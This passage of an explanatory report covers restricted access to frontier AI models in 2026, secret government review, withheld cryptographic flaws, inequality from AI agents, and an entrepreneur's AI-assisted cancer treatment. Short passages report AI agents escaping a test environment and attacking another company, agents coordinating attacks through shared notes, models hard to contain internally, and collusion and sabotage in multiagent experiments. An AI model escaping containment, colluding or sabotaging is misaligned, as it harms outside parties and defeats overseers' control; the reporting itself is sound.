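The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations on 26 June, about 100 of them according to Quartz. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after 19 days offline. For five days, approved American institutions could use Mythos 5, the more powerful version, while nobody outside Anthropic could use Fable 5, the safer one.

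Also on 26 June, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of customers instead of the public. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that the government requested the limit and that OpenAI had told it who the customers were, but this does not establish that the government could reject any of them. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that the administration had approved all of the roughly 20 customers. According to The Next Web (2026), Bloomberg reported that officials approved access customer by customer.

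CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Government intervention had so far delayed public access by two or three weeks at a time, whereas open-weight developers usually take months to catch up.

### How voluntary the process is

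On 14 July the White House launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the June order had called for. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) noted that important questions about it remained open. The White House announcement (2026) describes a system for collecting reports of flaws, checking them and coordinating repairs, but contains nothing about deciding who may use a model.

Three days later CNBC reported that Gold Eagle would require Anthropic and OpenAI to get explicit government approval for their lists of Glasswing and Daybreak partners, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. CNBC cited two unnamed people. An unnamed White House official denied that the administration approves private companies' releases. The official told reporters that taking part is voluntary and that the companies alone choose when to release a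 model and how widely, according to Quartz.

Other statements seem to conflict with that denial. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote publicly that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic also said it had restored Mythos 5 after "the US government's approval". But both statements concern models under export controls, which gave the department a legal power to refuse. They show that the government approved access in June, but they don't confirm that Gold Eagle approves partner lists.

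A request can also be hard to refuse even when it isn't compulsory. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that when OpenAI "voluntarily" agreed to limit GPT-5.6, it must have noticed what had just happened to Anthropic. Nobody has shown that this was OpenAI's reason, but the government made its request within two weeks of taking Anthropic's products off the market, and Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again.

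On 4 August, officials took leading AI companies through the review framework that the June order required. The White House had no plans to publish it, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Most of what outsiders know about its contents therefore comes from unnamed people who were briefed on it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, gives their account:

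- The framework covers only closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but it defines neither term clearly.
- Companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch, for a review of up to 30 days.
- During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, and the developer's own employees have limited access to it.

More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework. It was still unpublished in mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed basic questions that remained unanswered, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing them with foreign governments.

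### Access in late 2026

By November, Anthropic was routinely releasing public and restricted versions of the same underlying model, as it did again with Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, but security teams and life scientists must apply for Mythos 5.2 through separate verification programmes. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of what Mythos Preview cost in April, so price is even less of a barrier than it was.

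For most work the restriction makes little difference. On a test of scientific research tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes such gaps to tasks that trigger Fable's safeguards. A patient who wants help reading a scan report loses almost nothing by using the public version. The difference is much larger for someone who wants to break into a computer network or do biology that the safeguards classify as dangerous. Someone doing that kind of biology without the backing of a laboratory or employer may find it hard to pass the vetting, however much they can pay.

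Anthropic also keeps some control over the organisations it approves. It normally stores Mythos users' data for 30 days to check for misuse, although some security customers are exempt. An approved user who did something alarming could lose access.

Google has also restricted a leading model. When the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first in its general ranking on 28 October, Google had opened the model only to selected users. Unlike Mythos, Carbon is not reserved for security or biology work. It scored 53.9% on one test of business workflows, against 51.4% for Fable 5.2, which came out later. Early users of such a model could gain an ordinary commercial advantage, but probably a brief one, because competitors released similarly strong models within weeks.

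### Models that stay inside the company

A developer can use a model for as long as it likes before any of these stages. On 24 November, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that both companies have struggled to contain or control them in internal tests. According to the report, *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely, and staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

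The claim that the internal models are far more powerful than the released ones comes from unnamed insiders. In reply, OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back. Neither company said how far ahead its internal models are.

The evidence is firmer that unreleased models exist and can be hard to contain. In July, OpenAI confirmed that its software had escaped a testing environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. Its researchers later traced the incident to early May, when agents evaluating an unreleased model began leaving one another notes and sharing partly finished attacks. A model can thus affect others before anyone outside the company knows it exists.

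Keeping a dangerous model internal protects the public from outsiders who would misuse it, but it also gives the developer exclusive access. The company can use the model to write code, look for flaws in other people's software or help design its successor. Customers and competitors cannot test the model, so they cannot judge how much of an advantage this brings. The reported August framework would limit staff access only during the government's review. If companies submit models just before launch, a model that its developer never intends to launch might never be reviewed.

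### The withheld cryptographic findings

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that tests of unreleased models had led researchers at each company, working independently, to weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods that keep internet traffic secure. Because the mathematics itself is at fault, people can't just correct a programming mistake and have to replace the affected methods.

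The companies did not name the methods. They told the US government first and worked out with officials how much to make public and when. Only a limited group can see the findings, and the companies are keeping their methods and the exact dates of discovery secret, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery as new and valid after a US briefing. Two companies and at least two governments therefore know something about the security of everyone's communications that others can't check.

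A clear reason to withhold the details is that anyone who learned how to exploit the weaknesses could use them against people who had not yet switched to safer methods. The companies did give the public the most useful advice, which is to move to the newer "post-quantum" standards. The findings do not affect these standards, which rely on different mathematics. Everyone can begin switching without knowing which older methods are weak. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned their own switch for several years from now, but have moved it up to the first half of 2027.

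But people with the details can plan better, because they know which systems to replace first and how urgent the work is. A small bank without them has to choose between rushing everything and trusting a general assurance. The public statements also conflicted. On 2 December, three US agencies said jointly that there was no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" in a separate notice the same day. The companies did not say in their statement whether the weaknesses affect the mathematics that protects Bitcoin payments. Anyone who knew the answer could have traded on it, although there is no evidence that anyone did.

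The secrecy is probably temporary. Two companies found the weaknesses independently, which suggests that others with similarly capable models could find them too, and the joint statement warns that American laboratories are not the only ones. This knowledge is also harder to contain than a model, because a stolen model needs powerful computers to run, while the idea behind an attack might fit in a few pages. The advantage of knowing the weaknesses will shrink as other people replace the weak methods, and it could end suddenly if someone else publishes the discovery.

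### The case for restricting access

Developers mainly argue that defenders need a head start. Finding a flaw helps an attacker immediately, but a defender must also write a fix, test it and persuade users to install it. By early June, Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws with Mythos Preview. If everyone had received the model in April, attackers could have started looking for the same flaws that day. Simon Willison, a software developer who works for neither company, judged the restriction necessary in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (Willison, 2026).

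The benefits can also reach people without access to Mythos. When the Linux Foundation or Apple repairs its software, every user of that software is safer. Giving a powerful tool to a few large organisations is easier to defend when their work protects others than when it only helps them compete. This defence is weaker for organisations that run old or custom-built software, because Glasswing partners might never examine it. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools.

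A head start is worth more the longer it lasts. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, but its staff later judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had reached that level of hacking ability in about three months. Both Anthropic and OpenAI say that repairing flaws has become the bottleneck, because models now find them faster than people can fix them. Early access therefore helps a partner less if it can't fix most of the flaws it finds before others have similar models.

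Supporters also argue that restriction limits misuse. A developer can check users' identities, monitor what they do and cut off their access. It can also use safeguards to give the public most of a model's abilities without the most dangerous ones, but Anthropic accepts that no developer can yet make safeguards impossible to bypass. If the developer reserves the least restricted version for vetted users, anyone else has to bypass the safeguards to get the same help.

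Anthropic would accept the government having the power to block unsafe releases. It objected to the process behind the June directive because it wants that power to come from a law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

### The case against restriction as practised

Many critics accept some vetting but object to secret rules. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained in June that officials were deciding company by company who gets the newest models: "No law. No process. No oversight." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, described the August framework as a "de facto licensing regime". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision to keep it secret "baffling". A company cannot contest its exclusion if it doesn't know the criteria, and voters cannot tell whether officials chose partners for their importance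 to security or for their political connections. None of the critics has shown that officials did favour the well connected.

Secrecy can also favour the companies that help to write the rules. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the September letter's signatories, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, argued that secrecy entrenches the largest laboratories while everyone else works without seeing the framework. The White House had previewed the framework to selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers.

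Open-weight developers disagree about how their apparent exemption from review will affect them. They may reach the market sooner by avoiding the delay, but customers may come to prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval. Some smaller laboratories aren't sure whether they could submit a model at all. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, another think tank, argues that a voluntary process for closed models alone "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of leading companies, as quoted in TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). The framework could therefore help large companies in some ways and hurt them in others, and outsiders can't judge the balance without seeing its terms.

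OpenAI took part in the June restrictions but objected to making them permanent. It argued that government control of access keeps the best tools from ordinary users, businesses, foreign partners and the security workers who need them. Outside researchers who check models for safety problems also have difficulty getting access. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that these evaluators will need more access as models become more sophisticated. If only companies and governments can test a model, the public has to take their word for how dangerous it is.

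Foreign users have the least control over who gets the strongest models. The June directive excluded them by nationality, regardless of their work, and at the start of July Axios described the administration as blocking allies from the strongest models. Fable has since become available worldwide again, and Glasswing and Daybreak both recruited partners abroad before or during the restrictions. Still, a foreign hospital that uses an American model to protect its network depends on the US government, in which it has no say.

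The hospital may look for another supplier. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, has warned that restrictions could make the United States lose its lead, because "the rest of the world won't play by our rules". He was reacting to Moonshot's July release of Kimi K3, which matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent test. Kimi K3 was much weaker than American models at cyberattacks, so it was a poor substitute for Mythos. But by November the hospital could download Kimi K3.1 Pro and run it without asking Anthropic or the US government for permission.

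## What money buys when everyone can use the same model

When a model is sold to the public, a rich user and a poor one can ask it the same question and get equally good answers. The rich user can also pay for a better model, or to run a thousand copies at once. Sharp and colleagues use the term "agentic inequality" for the differences in power and outcomes that may follow from unequal access to AI agents.

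### Availability, quality and quantity

Their framework separates three things that people can have more or less of:

- Availability is whether someone can use an agent at all. It has to be on sale and legal where they live, and they need a connection, enough money, and an interface and language they can manage.
- Quality is how well a single agent works. This includes its reasoning and knowledge, its speed and reliability, its ability to use other software, and tendencies such as how hard it bargains.
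- Quantity is how many agents someone can run.

Sharp and colleagues think an agent's reasoning and its ability to use other software matter most for inequality. An agent that can't log in to anything can only give advice. Cheaper computing may give nearly everyone an agent that reasons well, but banks, cloud companies and software platforms might still decide which agents can connect to their systems.

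AI companies usually charge more per token for more capable models, and complex tasks use more tokens, so better results tend to cost more. Under the framework, the likely outcome is wide access to basic agents, with continued inequality in the most valuable uses. For many tasks, though, a cheap agent may be good enough. People with fewer alternatives may depend on their agents more. If an agent misreads a tenancy agreement, a tenant with a solicitor will probably find out, but one who relies on the agent alone may not.

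In the framework, agents differ from earlier technologies in two ways. They allow delegation at scale, so someone who runs many agents is more like an employer than a person with a better tool. They may also compete directly, negotiating, bidding and planning against each other on their users' behalf. Neither is completely new, since rich people have always been able to hire staff, and trading firms' algorithms competed with each other long before language models existed. But agents could extend delegation and competition to more kinds of work and more disputes, and they lower the cost of each extra worker.

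### What more agents add

Running several agents on one problem helps because each may try a different approach. If each attempt has an independent chance p of succeeding, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one agent has a 10% chance of solving a problem, ten agents working independently have a 65% chance that at least one will solve it. On an easier problem, where one agent succeeds 90% of the time, nine more can add at most ten percentage points. This fits a finding Sharp and colleagues cite, that extra agents bring larger gains on harder tasks.

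But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that 40% of a set of problems depend on something the model has wrong, so no copy ever solves them. Each attempt at the rest succeeds one time in six. A single agent still solves 10% of the whole set, but adding more agents now helps much less.

| Number of agents | Problems solved if attempts are independent | Problems solved if all copies fail on the same 40% |
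|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 50% |
| 20 | 88% | 58% |
| 50 | 99% | 60% |

In the right-hand column, going from 20 agents to 50 costs two and a half times as much but solves fewer than two more problems per hundred. Adding a second model that doesn't share the first one's mistakes would help more than adding another thirty copies. Research on groups of agents also finds that returns can diminish sharply when the agents are alike, and that a varied group can do better than a larger, more uniform one. Someone with a modest budget and a sensible mix of models might therefore get close to the results of someone who spends far more.

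The calculation also assumes that somebody can recognise the right answer, but a patient choosing between fifty treatment plans may not be able to. If forty copies agree on a plan, they may all have made the same mistake.

An institution's staff divide up the work and depend on each other, so replacing an institution takes more than repeated attempts at a task. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate efficiently when one can treat another as a tool, sending it a defined request and getting back a defined result. They do worse as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy, and Anthropic's experiments produced coordination failures, collusion and sabotage. For now, a large budget can buy many attempts at a problem more reliably than a working organisation.

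### The people who supervise the agents

Even a well-organised group of agents needs someone to tell it what to do and check the results. Anthropic's staff have had trouble keeping up. By August 2026, agents' hours of interactive work there outnumbered employees' hours six to one, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Instead they took on the extra work of building tools to monitor the agents.

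*‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of the delays in Anthropic's Claude sessions came from agents waiting for a person. OpenAI's researchers also have to step in often. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) found that people intervened at least once in more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours.

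A company can deal with this by hiring more people who know how to direct agents. A rich individual can do the same, but those employees can object to what they are asked to do, so one person is less likely to be able to quietly command the equivalent of a research institute. The need for such employees may shrink, because agents have been finishing longer tasks without help.

### A researcher's AI bill

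OpenAI published a second report under the same title in November. OpenAI's median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at the list prices outside customers pay, which would be $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), the heaviest users used up to $23,000 a day, which would be $5.75 million a year.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Plus in 2023 at $20 a month, or $240 a year. The median researcher's usage would cost 2,500 times as much. This comparison overstates the difference because subscribers pay a flat fee instead of paying for each token, and a heavy user can get much more than $20 worth of usage a month at list prices.

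It is also a poor measure of how much more the researcher benefits. OpenAI doesn't pay its own list prices, and a researcher who doesn't pay has little reason to stop when the next query is worth less than it costs. Spending has also risen much faster than any measure of results. The median was $14 a day in late March, according to the investor Tunguz, so it grew about 170-fold in roughly seven months. The share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed unaided doubled, from 23% in March to 46% in October. Researchers were also handing agents more work, so the benefit could easily have more than doubled, but nothing suggests it grew 170-fold.

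Researchers' output doesn't settle the matter either. OpenAI's researchers wrote more code and ran more experiments in 2026, but OpenAI warns that such figures are hard to interpret. Its computing capacity also grew, which would have allowed more experiments anyway. As agents take over some tasks, the remaining ones also take up more of researchers' time and limit the overall pace. In November, agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but at only about a quarter of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Writing that code will therefore limit the pace of a team that needs to do both.

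METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, finds it hard to tell how much AI has accelerated AI research, despite many credible claims that it has. Most benchmarks for such work either have no human score for comparison or have one only for a person given 8 or 40 hours. Agents might also do well on textbook problems without being able to improve methods that experts have refined for years.

Anthropic's data come closer to measuring a benefit because they track the same employees over time. Employees' output rose as they adopted new AI tools, and the company produced more code per person and closed more sales per representative. But people may adopt a new tool just when they have a lot to finish, so the tools might not account for the whole rise.

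The first few dollars a person spends on AI may well bring more benefit than the last thousand. For example, if a chatbot detects a harmful interaction between two of a patient's medicines, a few cents' worth of tokens might prevent a hospital stay.

A very rich person could easily afford the $600,000 of AI that a median researcher at OpenAI uses in a year, but OpenAI has a whole research organisation working this way. At the same rate, a thousand researchers would use $600 million of AI a year. If the quantity of AI used turns out to be decisive, large companies and governments will benefit far more than rich individuals.

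### When agents bargain with each other

Model quality matters most directly when one person's agent deals with another's. In December 2025, Anthropic tested this with 69 of its employees, who each had belongings to sell and $100 to spend. Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted, and their agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals without consulting them. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes four parallel versions of the market. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants didn't know about this difference.

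People with Opus did better:

- They completed about two more deals each.
- As sellers, they got $2.68 more for the same item. As buyers, they paid $2.45 less. The average price was $20.05, so either difference was worth 12 or 13%.
- When an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent, the average price was $24.18, compared with $18.63 when both sides had Opus.

In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

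The people with weaker agents mostly didn't notice that their deals were worse. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus deals at 4.05 and Haiku deals at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. Someone with a weaker agent could therefore lose a little on every transaction and never see a reason to complain or upgrade. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no statistically significant difference.

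These were colleagues trading small items in a friendly market, and Anthropic has an interest in showing that its more expensive model is worth the money. Businesses dealing with strangers might use the advantage more aggressively. But the advantage disappears once both sides have the same model, and in late 2026 most people can pay for a very good one. Sharp and colleagues also suggest that widely available consumer agents could compare prices and flag deceptive offers, which would help people who now face a company's sales department alone.

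Anthropic followed this with a market in second-hand books, in which employees at six offices told their agents what they liked to read in a five-minute chat. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) again found that the choice of model affected negotiations more than the instructions did. But the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented. When shown pairs of books, an agent agreed with its user about which was better 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A user can improve on that for free by talking to the agent for longer.

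### Who uses AI now

Anthropic divides each country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population, so a country scores 1 if the two shares are equal. In September 2025, Singapore scored 4.6, Canada 2.9, Indonesia 0.36, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. Per working-age person, Singapore used Claude about 23 times as much as Nigeria did.

Income explains much of the difference in use between countries. Anthropic found that a country with 1% higher GDP per person had on average 0.7% higher use, so a country twice as rich would use Claude about 60% more. In January 2026 the differences between countries remained, but use within the United States was becoming more even. If that continues, Anthropic (2026) expects use per person to be equal across the states in two to five years. Income matters less there than the kind of work people do, and states with more computer and mathematical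 professionals use Claude more.

None of this shows that poorer countries lack access. Countries with high use tend to have good internet connections, which people need to use Claude, but they also have more office work, which gives people more reasons to use it. A Nigerian accountant who lacks access because of an unreliable connection lowers the country's score, and so does a farmer who has a chatbot on his phone but rarely needs it. A cheaper subscription wouldn't help the farmer and might not help the accountant much. Some people also choose not to use AI for ethical or practical reasons.

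The figures also cover only Claude, and people in poorer countries may prefer other models. ChatGPT has grown rapidly in low- and middle-income countries, which Sharp and colleagues attribute partly to people being able to use it in ordinary language. The Financial Times reported Anthropic's January findings as a warning that rich countries' greater use of AI could deepen inequality. *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* (2026) argues that the underlying research doesn't really support that conclusion, and questions how well GDP explains adoption.

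How people use Claude also varies by country. Where use is low, a larger share is for coding, which suggests that programmers adopted it first. Where use is high, people also turn to it for education, science and other work. Axios' *Anthropic data shows uneven AI adoption* (2025) reports that people in richer countries mainly use Claude to assist them, while those in poorer countries more often hand over the whole task. The researchers thought it too early to predict how this would affect jobs.

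### Who gains from equal access

In most early experiments that gave people of different skill levels the same AI, the weaker workers gained most. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (*Generative AI at Work*, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support workers whose company introduced, in stages, an AI assistant that suggested replies during customer chats. Workers who had the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Newer and less skilled workers became faster and better, while the most skilled became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little.

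Noy and Zhang found a similar pattern in *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence* (2023). They gave writing tasks to 453 professionals with degrees and let a random half use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time and produced work that graders rated 18% higher, and the gap between strong and weak writers shrank. In *The effects of generative AI on high-skilled work* (2026), Cui and colleagues pooled three field experiments covering 4,867 software developers. Developers with an AI coding assistant completed about 26% more tasks, and the less experienced ones gained most.

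*The uneven impact of generative artificial intelligence on entrepreneurial performance* (Otis et al., 2026) describes an experiment in Kenya that had the opposite result. Small-business owners received either a GPT-4 adviser they could message on WhatsApp or a standard training guide. On average, the adviser had no detectable effect on business performance. But owners who had been doing well before the experiment improved by about 15%, and those who had been doing badly did about 8% worse than similar owners without the adviser.

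The difference probably comes from how much the user had to decide. A support worker deals with one customer's problem at a time, and the assistant was trained on the company's own conversations, so it could suggest what the best workers already did, which left those workers little to learn from it. A business owner had to decide what to ask, which suggestions suited the business, and how to carry them out, and advice that helped one shop, such as cutting prices, could ruin another.

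The outcome researchers measure also matters. A grader can judge a press release as soon as the writer finishes it, and a weak writer can submit the model's draft almost unchanged. Profit depends on customers, competitors and cash, none of which the adviser supplied. Someone trying to do without an institution is usually closer to the Kenyan owner's position. A patient arranging treatment outside a hospital, for example, has no supervisor or standard procedure to catch mistakes.

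All four experiments tested assistants that advised people or helped them with a task. Sharp and colleagues doubt that weaker workers would still gain if these assistants were replaced by agents that run a whole process with little human input. If the agent does the work, a beginner no longer needs the skill that the assistant used to supply, but the company may not need to employ a beginner at all. Axios reported in 2025 that higher-skilled workers were benefiting more from Claude than entry-level ones, perhaps because they could fill in what it didn't know. At Anthropic, junior roles have since become a smaller share of technical hiring, and managers there increasingly look for autonomy and judgment over technical expertise.

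## People who used AI and money to go beyond standard medicine

In early 2026, two technology entrepreneurs became well known for using AI to get cancer treatments that standard medicine had not offered. Sid Sijbrandij wanted treatment for himself, and Paul Conyngham, an Australian engineer, wanted it for his dog. In both cases AI mainly helped people find and interpret information. Clinics, universities and companies still made and gave the treatments, usually with someone else's permission.

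### Sijbrandij's treatment

In November 2022, doctors found a six-centimetre tumour growing from one of Sijbrandij's vertebrae. He had osteosarcoma, a bone cancer that affects fewer than 1,000 Americans a year. Surgeons removed the tumour and fused his spine. He then had radiation and chemotherapy so harsh that he needed four blood transfusions. He also took the experimental drug from Shasqi, his friend's company. Sijbrandij says the cancer went into remission for about a year and then came back.

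His oncologist had nothing left to recommend and suggested he look for a clinical trial, but osteosarcoma is rare in adults and no trial fitted him. At the end of 2024 he stepped down as GitLab's chief executive to focus on his treatment. He was a billionaire by then, according to *Going Founder Mode On Cancer*, a profile in The Century of Biology. He paid several private medical services to arrange tests and search for therapies. He also formed a panel of doctors, which he named after the committee that advises the FDA on cancer drugs, and hired Jacob Stern, a geneticist, to run the effort full time.

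Doctors usually order a test only if they know how they would act on the result. Sijbrandij's team ran every test it could get and worked out afterwards what to do with the data, which came to more than 30 terabytes. The team sequenced the tumour's DNA and RNA, examined its cells one by one, tried drugs on miniature tumours grown from his cells, and checked his blood every month for traces of cancer.

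The RNA results showed unusually high levels of FAP, a protein associated with the cells that heal wounds. Single-cell sequencing then showed that the cancer cells themselves were making it, so a drug that binds to FAP should reach them. One of the private medical services had found a clinic in Germany offering an experimental radioligand therapy, which attaches a radioactive atom to a molecule that binds to FAP. The doctors first used a version meant only for imaging, and the tumour lit up on the scan. Sijbrandij then had the treatment twice. About 60% of the tumour died and it shrank by 20%, which allowed surgeons to remove most of it.

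He received the personalised mRNA vaccine from Houston Methodist later, when he had no detectable cancer. It was meant to stop the disease returning. It carries instructions for making fragments of the mutated proteins in his tumour, so that his immune system learns to attack cells that contain them. In August 2026 he reported more than a year without detectable disease, though he does not call himself cured.

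He has also paid for treatments that he hopes never to use. One consists of immune cells engineered to kill any cell carrying B7-H3, another protein common in his tumour. In October 2025 he flew to Beijing for a scan that shows where in the body B7-H3 occurs. The scan found no cancer, but the signal from his liver was three and a half times as strong as in the 20 people scanned before him, so the engineered cells might have destroyed his liver. The cells' designer changed them to attack only cells that carry both B7-H3 and FAP, a protein that is scarce in the liver.

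### What AI did and what money did

| Step | AI's contribution | Money and contacts | Institution still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shasqi's drug | None reported | Friendship with the founder and a large investment in his company | The FDA, which gave single-patient permission |
| Search for options after the relapse | Reading lists, summaries and questions for specialists | Private medical services, two advisory boards and a full-time manager | Hospitals, for continuing care |
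| 30 terabytes of data | Code to combine the results, and first-pass analysis | Repeated tests and hired biologists | Hospitals that took and released the tissue, and laboratories that tested it |
| FAP finding | No clear part | Experts who analysed the single-cell data | Sequencing laboratories |
| Radioligand therapy | None reported | A private service that found it, and travel | The German clinic, then a hospital for surgery |
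| mRNA vaccine | Research on quality checks, and models that scored possible targets | Staff who could work closely with the vaccine's makers | Houston Methodist, which made it and ran the trial |

ChatGPT did much of the routine work. For example, it wrote code to put the test results into one format, because they came from different laboratories that sometimes recorded the same gene in incompatible ways. According to OpenAI's *How Sid Sijbrandij used ChatGPT to move faster than cancer* (2026), ChatGPT also identified signals in the gene data that the team's experts had already found, and suggested some new ideas to check. The overlap with the experts' findings suggests that the model was competent.

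Stern later built a more capable system of AI agents, which he described at the March 2026 talk hosted by OpenAI. The team had seen hints of a change in Sijbrandij's blood cells that can lead to leukaemia, possibly a side effect of his chemotherapy. Stern asked the agents about this in ordinary language. They searched the literature, chose what to look for, and analysed data from about 600,000 of Sijbrandij's blood cells in 30 minutes, for about $20. Stern said he would not trust such a report on its own. He used it to prepare for conversations with specialists, who examined the question in more depth, and the team now considers the risk settled.

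The dates don't support giving AI much of the credit for Sijbrandij's remission, although OpenAI wrote that the process "ultimately saved his life". The earliest uses of ChatGPT that Stern showed in detail are from the summer of 2025. The radioligand therapy and the surgery must have been over by about then, since Sijbrandij had been clear of detectable disease for more than a year by August 2026. The team may well have used AI earlier, but its best-documented uses were for the vaccine and the reserve treatments, neither of which produced the remission.

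Sijbrandij's money paid for second opinions as well as treatments. A scan once seemed to show that the cancer had spread throughout his lungs, which would have made it inoperable. Six of his seven doctors accepted the result, but the seventh, a sarcoma specialist, doubted it because osteosarcoma doesn't usually spread in that pattern. The marks turned out to be left over from COVID. Sijbrandij thinks an AI model might have raised the same possibility. If so, such a model would help a patient with only one doctor far more than it would have helped him.

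Sijbrandij calls his treatment very expensive but gives no total. Patrick Heizer, a biomedical engineer, estimated that it cost "tens of millions" of dollars, according to The Blaze's *We need to face the dark health care reality* (2026). Sijbrandij says giving one person a personalised therapy costs about $1 million. Sequencing and AI tools are far cheaper. He says basic RNA sequencing now costs about $50, a whole genome about $500, and a capable AI tool $20.

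### Bypass or privileged passage

Sijbrandij has used the FDA's single-patient route for five experimental drugs, and the agency accepted each application within 48 hours. Hospital ethics boards, which must also approve such treatments, gave him more trouble. He complains that a single member could block a treatment over a small concern. He recalls that one board was debating the wording of a document when he arrived for an operation at 7 a.m., and still hadn't signed off when staff wheeled him into the operating theatre at 3 p.m.

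All of these bodies could have turned him down, so for drugs and surgery this was privileged passage. Treatment in Germany took him outside the FDA's authority, but the established clinic that treated him still worked under German rules.

Sijbrandij came closer to bypassing institutions when deciding which treatments to try. A cancer patient normally relies on a hospital's specialists and treatment guidelines for these decisions. Sijbrandij's own team did much of this work and chose drug combinations that nobody had tested, although he made the final decisions with his oncologist. He also pays to run the freezers that store a drug its developer had abandoned, because his tumour has very high levels of the protein the drug targets. AI helped most with this research and planning, so it made him less dependent on institutions for advice.

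### What one recovery can show

Patients whose osteosarcoma returns after the first treatment typically survive only months, so Sijbrandij's remission is striking. But he says nobody can be certain what caused it. Around the time of the radioligand therapy, he was also receiving two checkpoint inhibitors (drugs that remove a natural brake on the immune system), infusions of immune cells, an immune stimulant and a virus that attacks tumours.

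The evidence is probably strongest for the radioligand therapy, because scans showed that it reached the tumour, and much of the tumour then died. T cells, which can kill cancer cells, rose from 19% of the immune cells in the tumour at the relapse to 89% after the treatment. Sijbrandij suspects that the radiation let in immune cells that the other drugs had already activated. If he is right, the radioligand might have done much less alone, and another patient would need to know which of the other drugs to take with it.

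There is also no comparison group. Sijbrandij was fairly young and otherwise healthy, and his cancer had come back in one place. Patients like him might do better than average whatever they took. He was willing to accept unusual risks, and has said he would rather die from a treatment than from the disease.

The public rarely hears about people who try the same approach and die. Suppose 200 patients try similar treatments that do nothing, and 2% do unusually well anyway. Those four will have remarkable stories, and the other 196 may never receive any public attention.

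Sijbrandij's case does show what is possible: a hospital can make a personalised vaccine in six months, the FDA can answer within two days, and a patient's own team can find a treatment his oncologist did not suggest. His case can also produce ideas for others to test. He has released his data for anyone to use without restriction, and the Rare Cancer Research Foundation's *Sid Sijbrandij's osteosarcoma dataset* describes the collection. In *From Small Clinical Trials to a Single Patient* (October 2026), the company Genialis announced an analysis covering 25 months of his disease.

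Sijbrandij accepts that his approach won't yet scale, partly because of the cost and partly because he had a friend working on sarcoma drugs and many other ways to get care. His foundation's programme, Future of Cancer Care Today, has started by connecting patients with information and support. He and Stern have also founded companies to do parts of the work for others, including one that searches a patient's tumour for proteins that drugs could target. The companies could make such care cheaper, but they also give both men a commercial reason to promote it. Advice from the two men has already helped Scott McKinney, who has the same cancer, but he is a researcher at OpenAI and so was also well connected.

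### A vaccine for a dog

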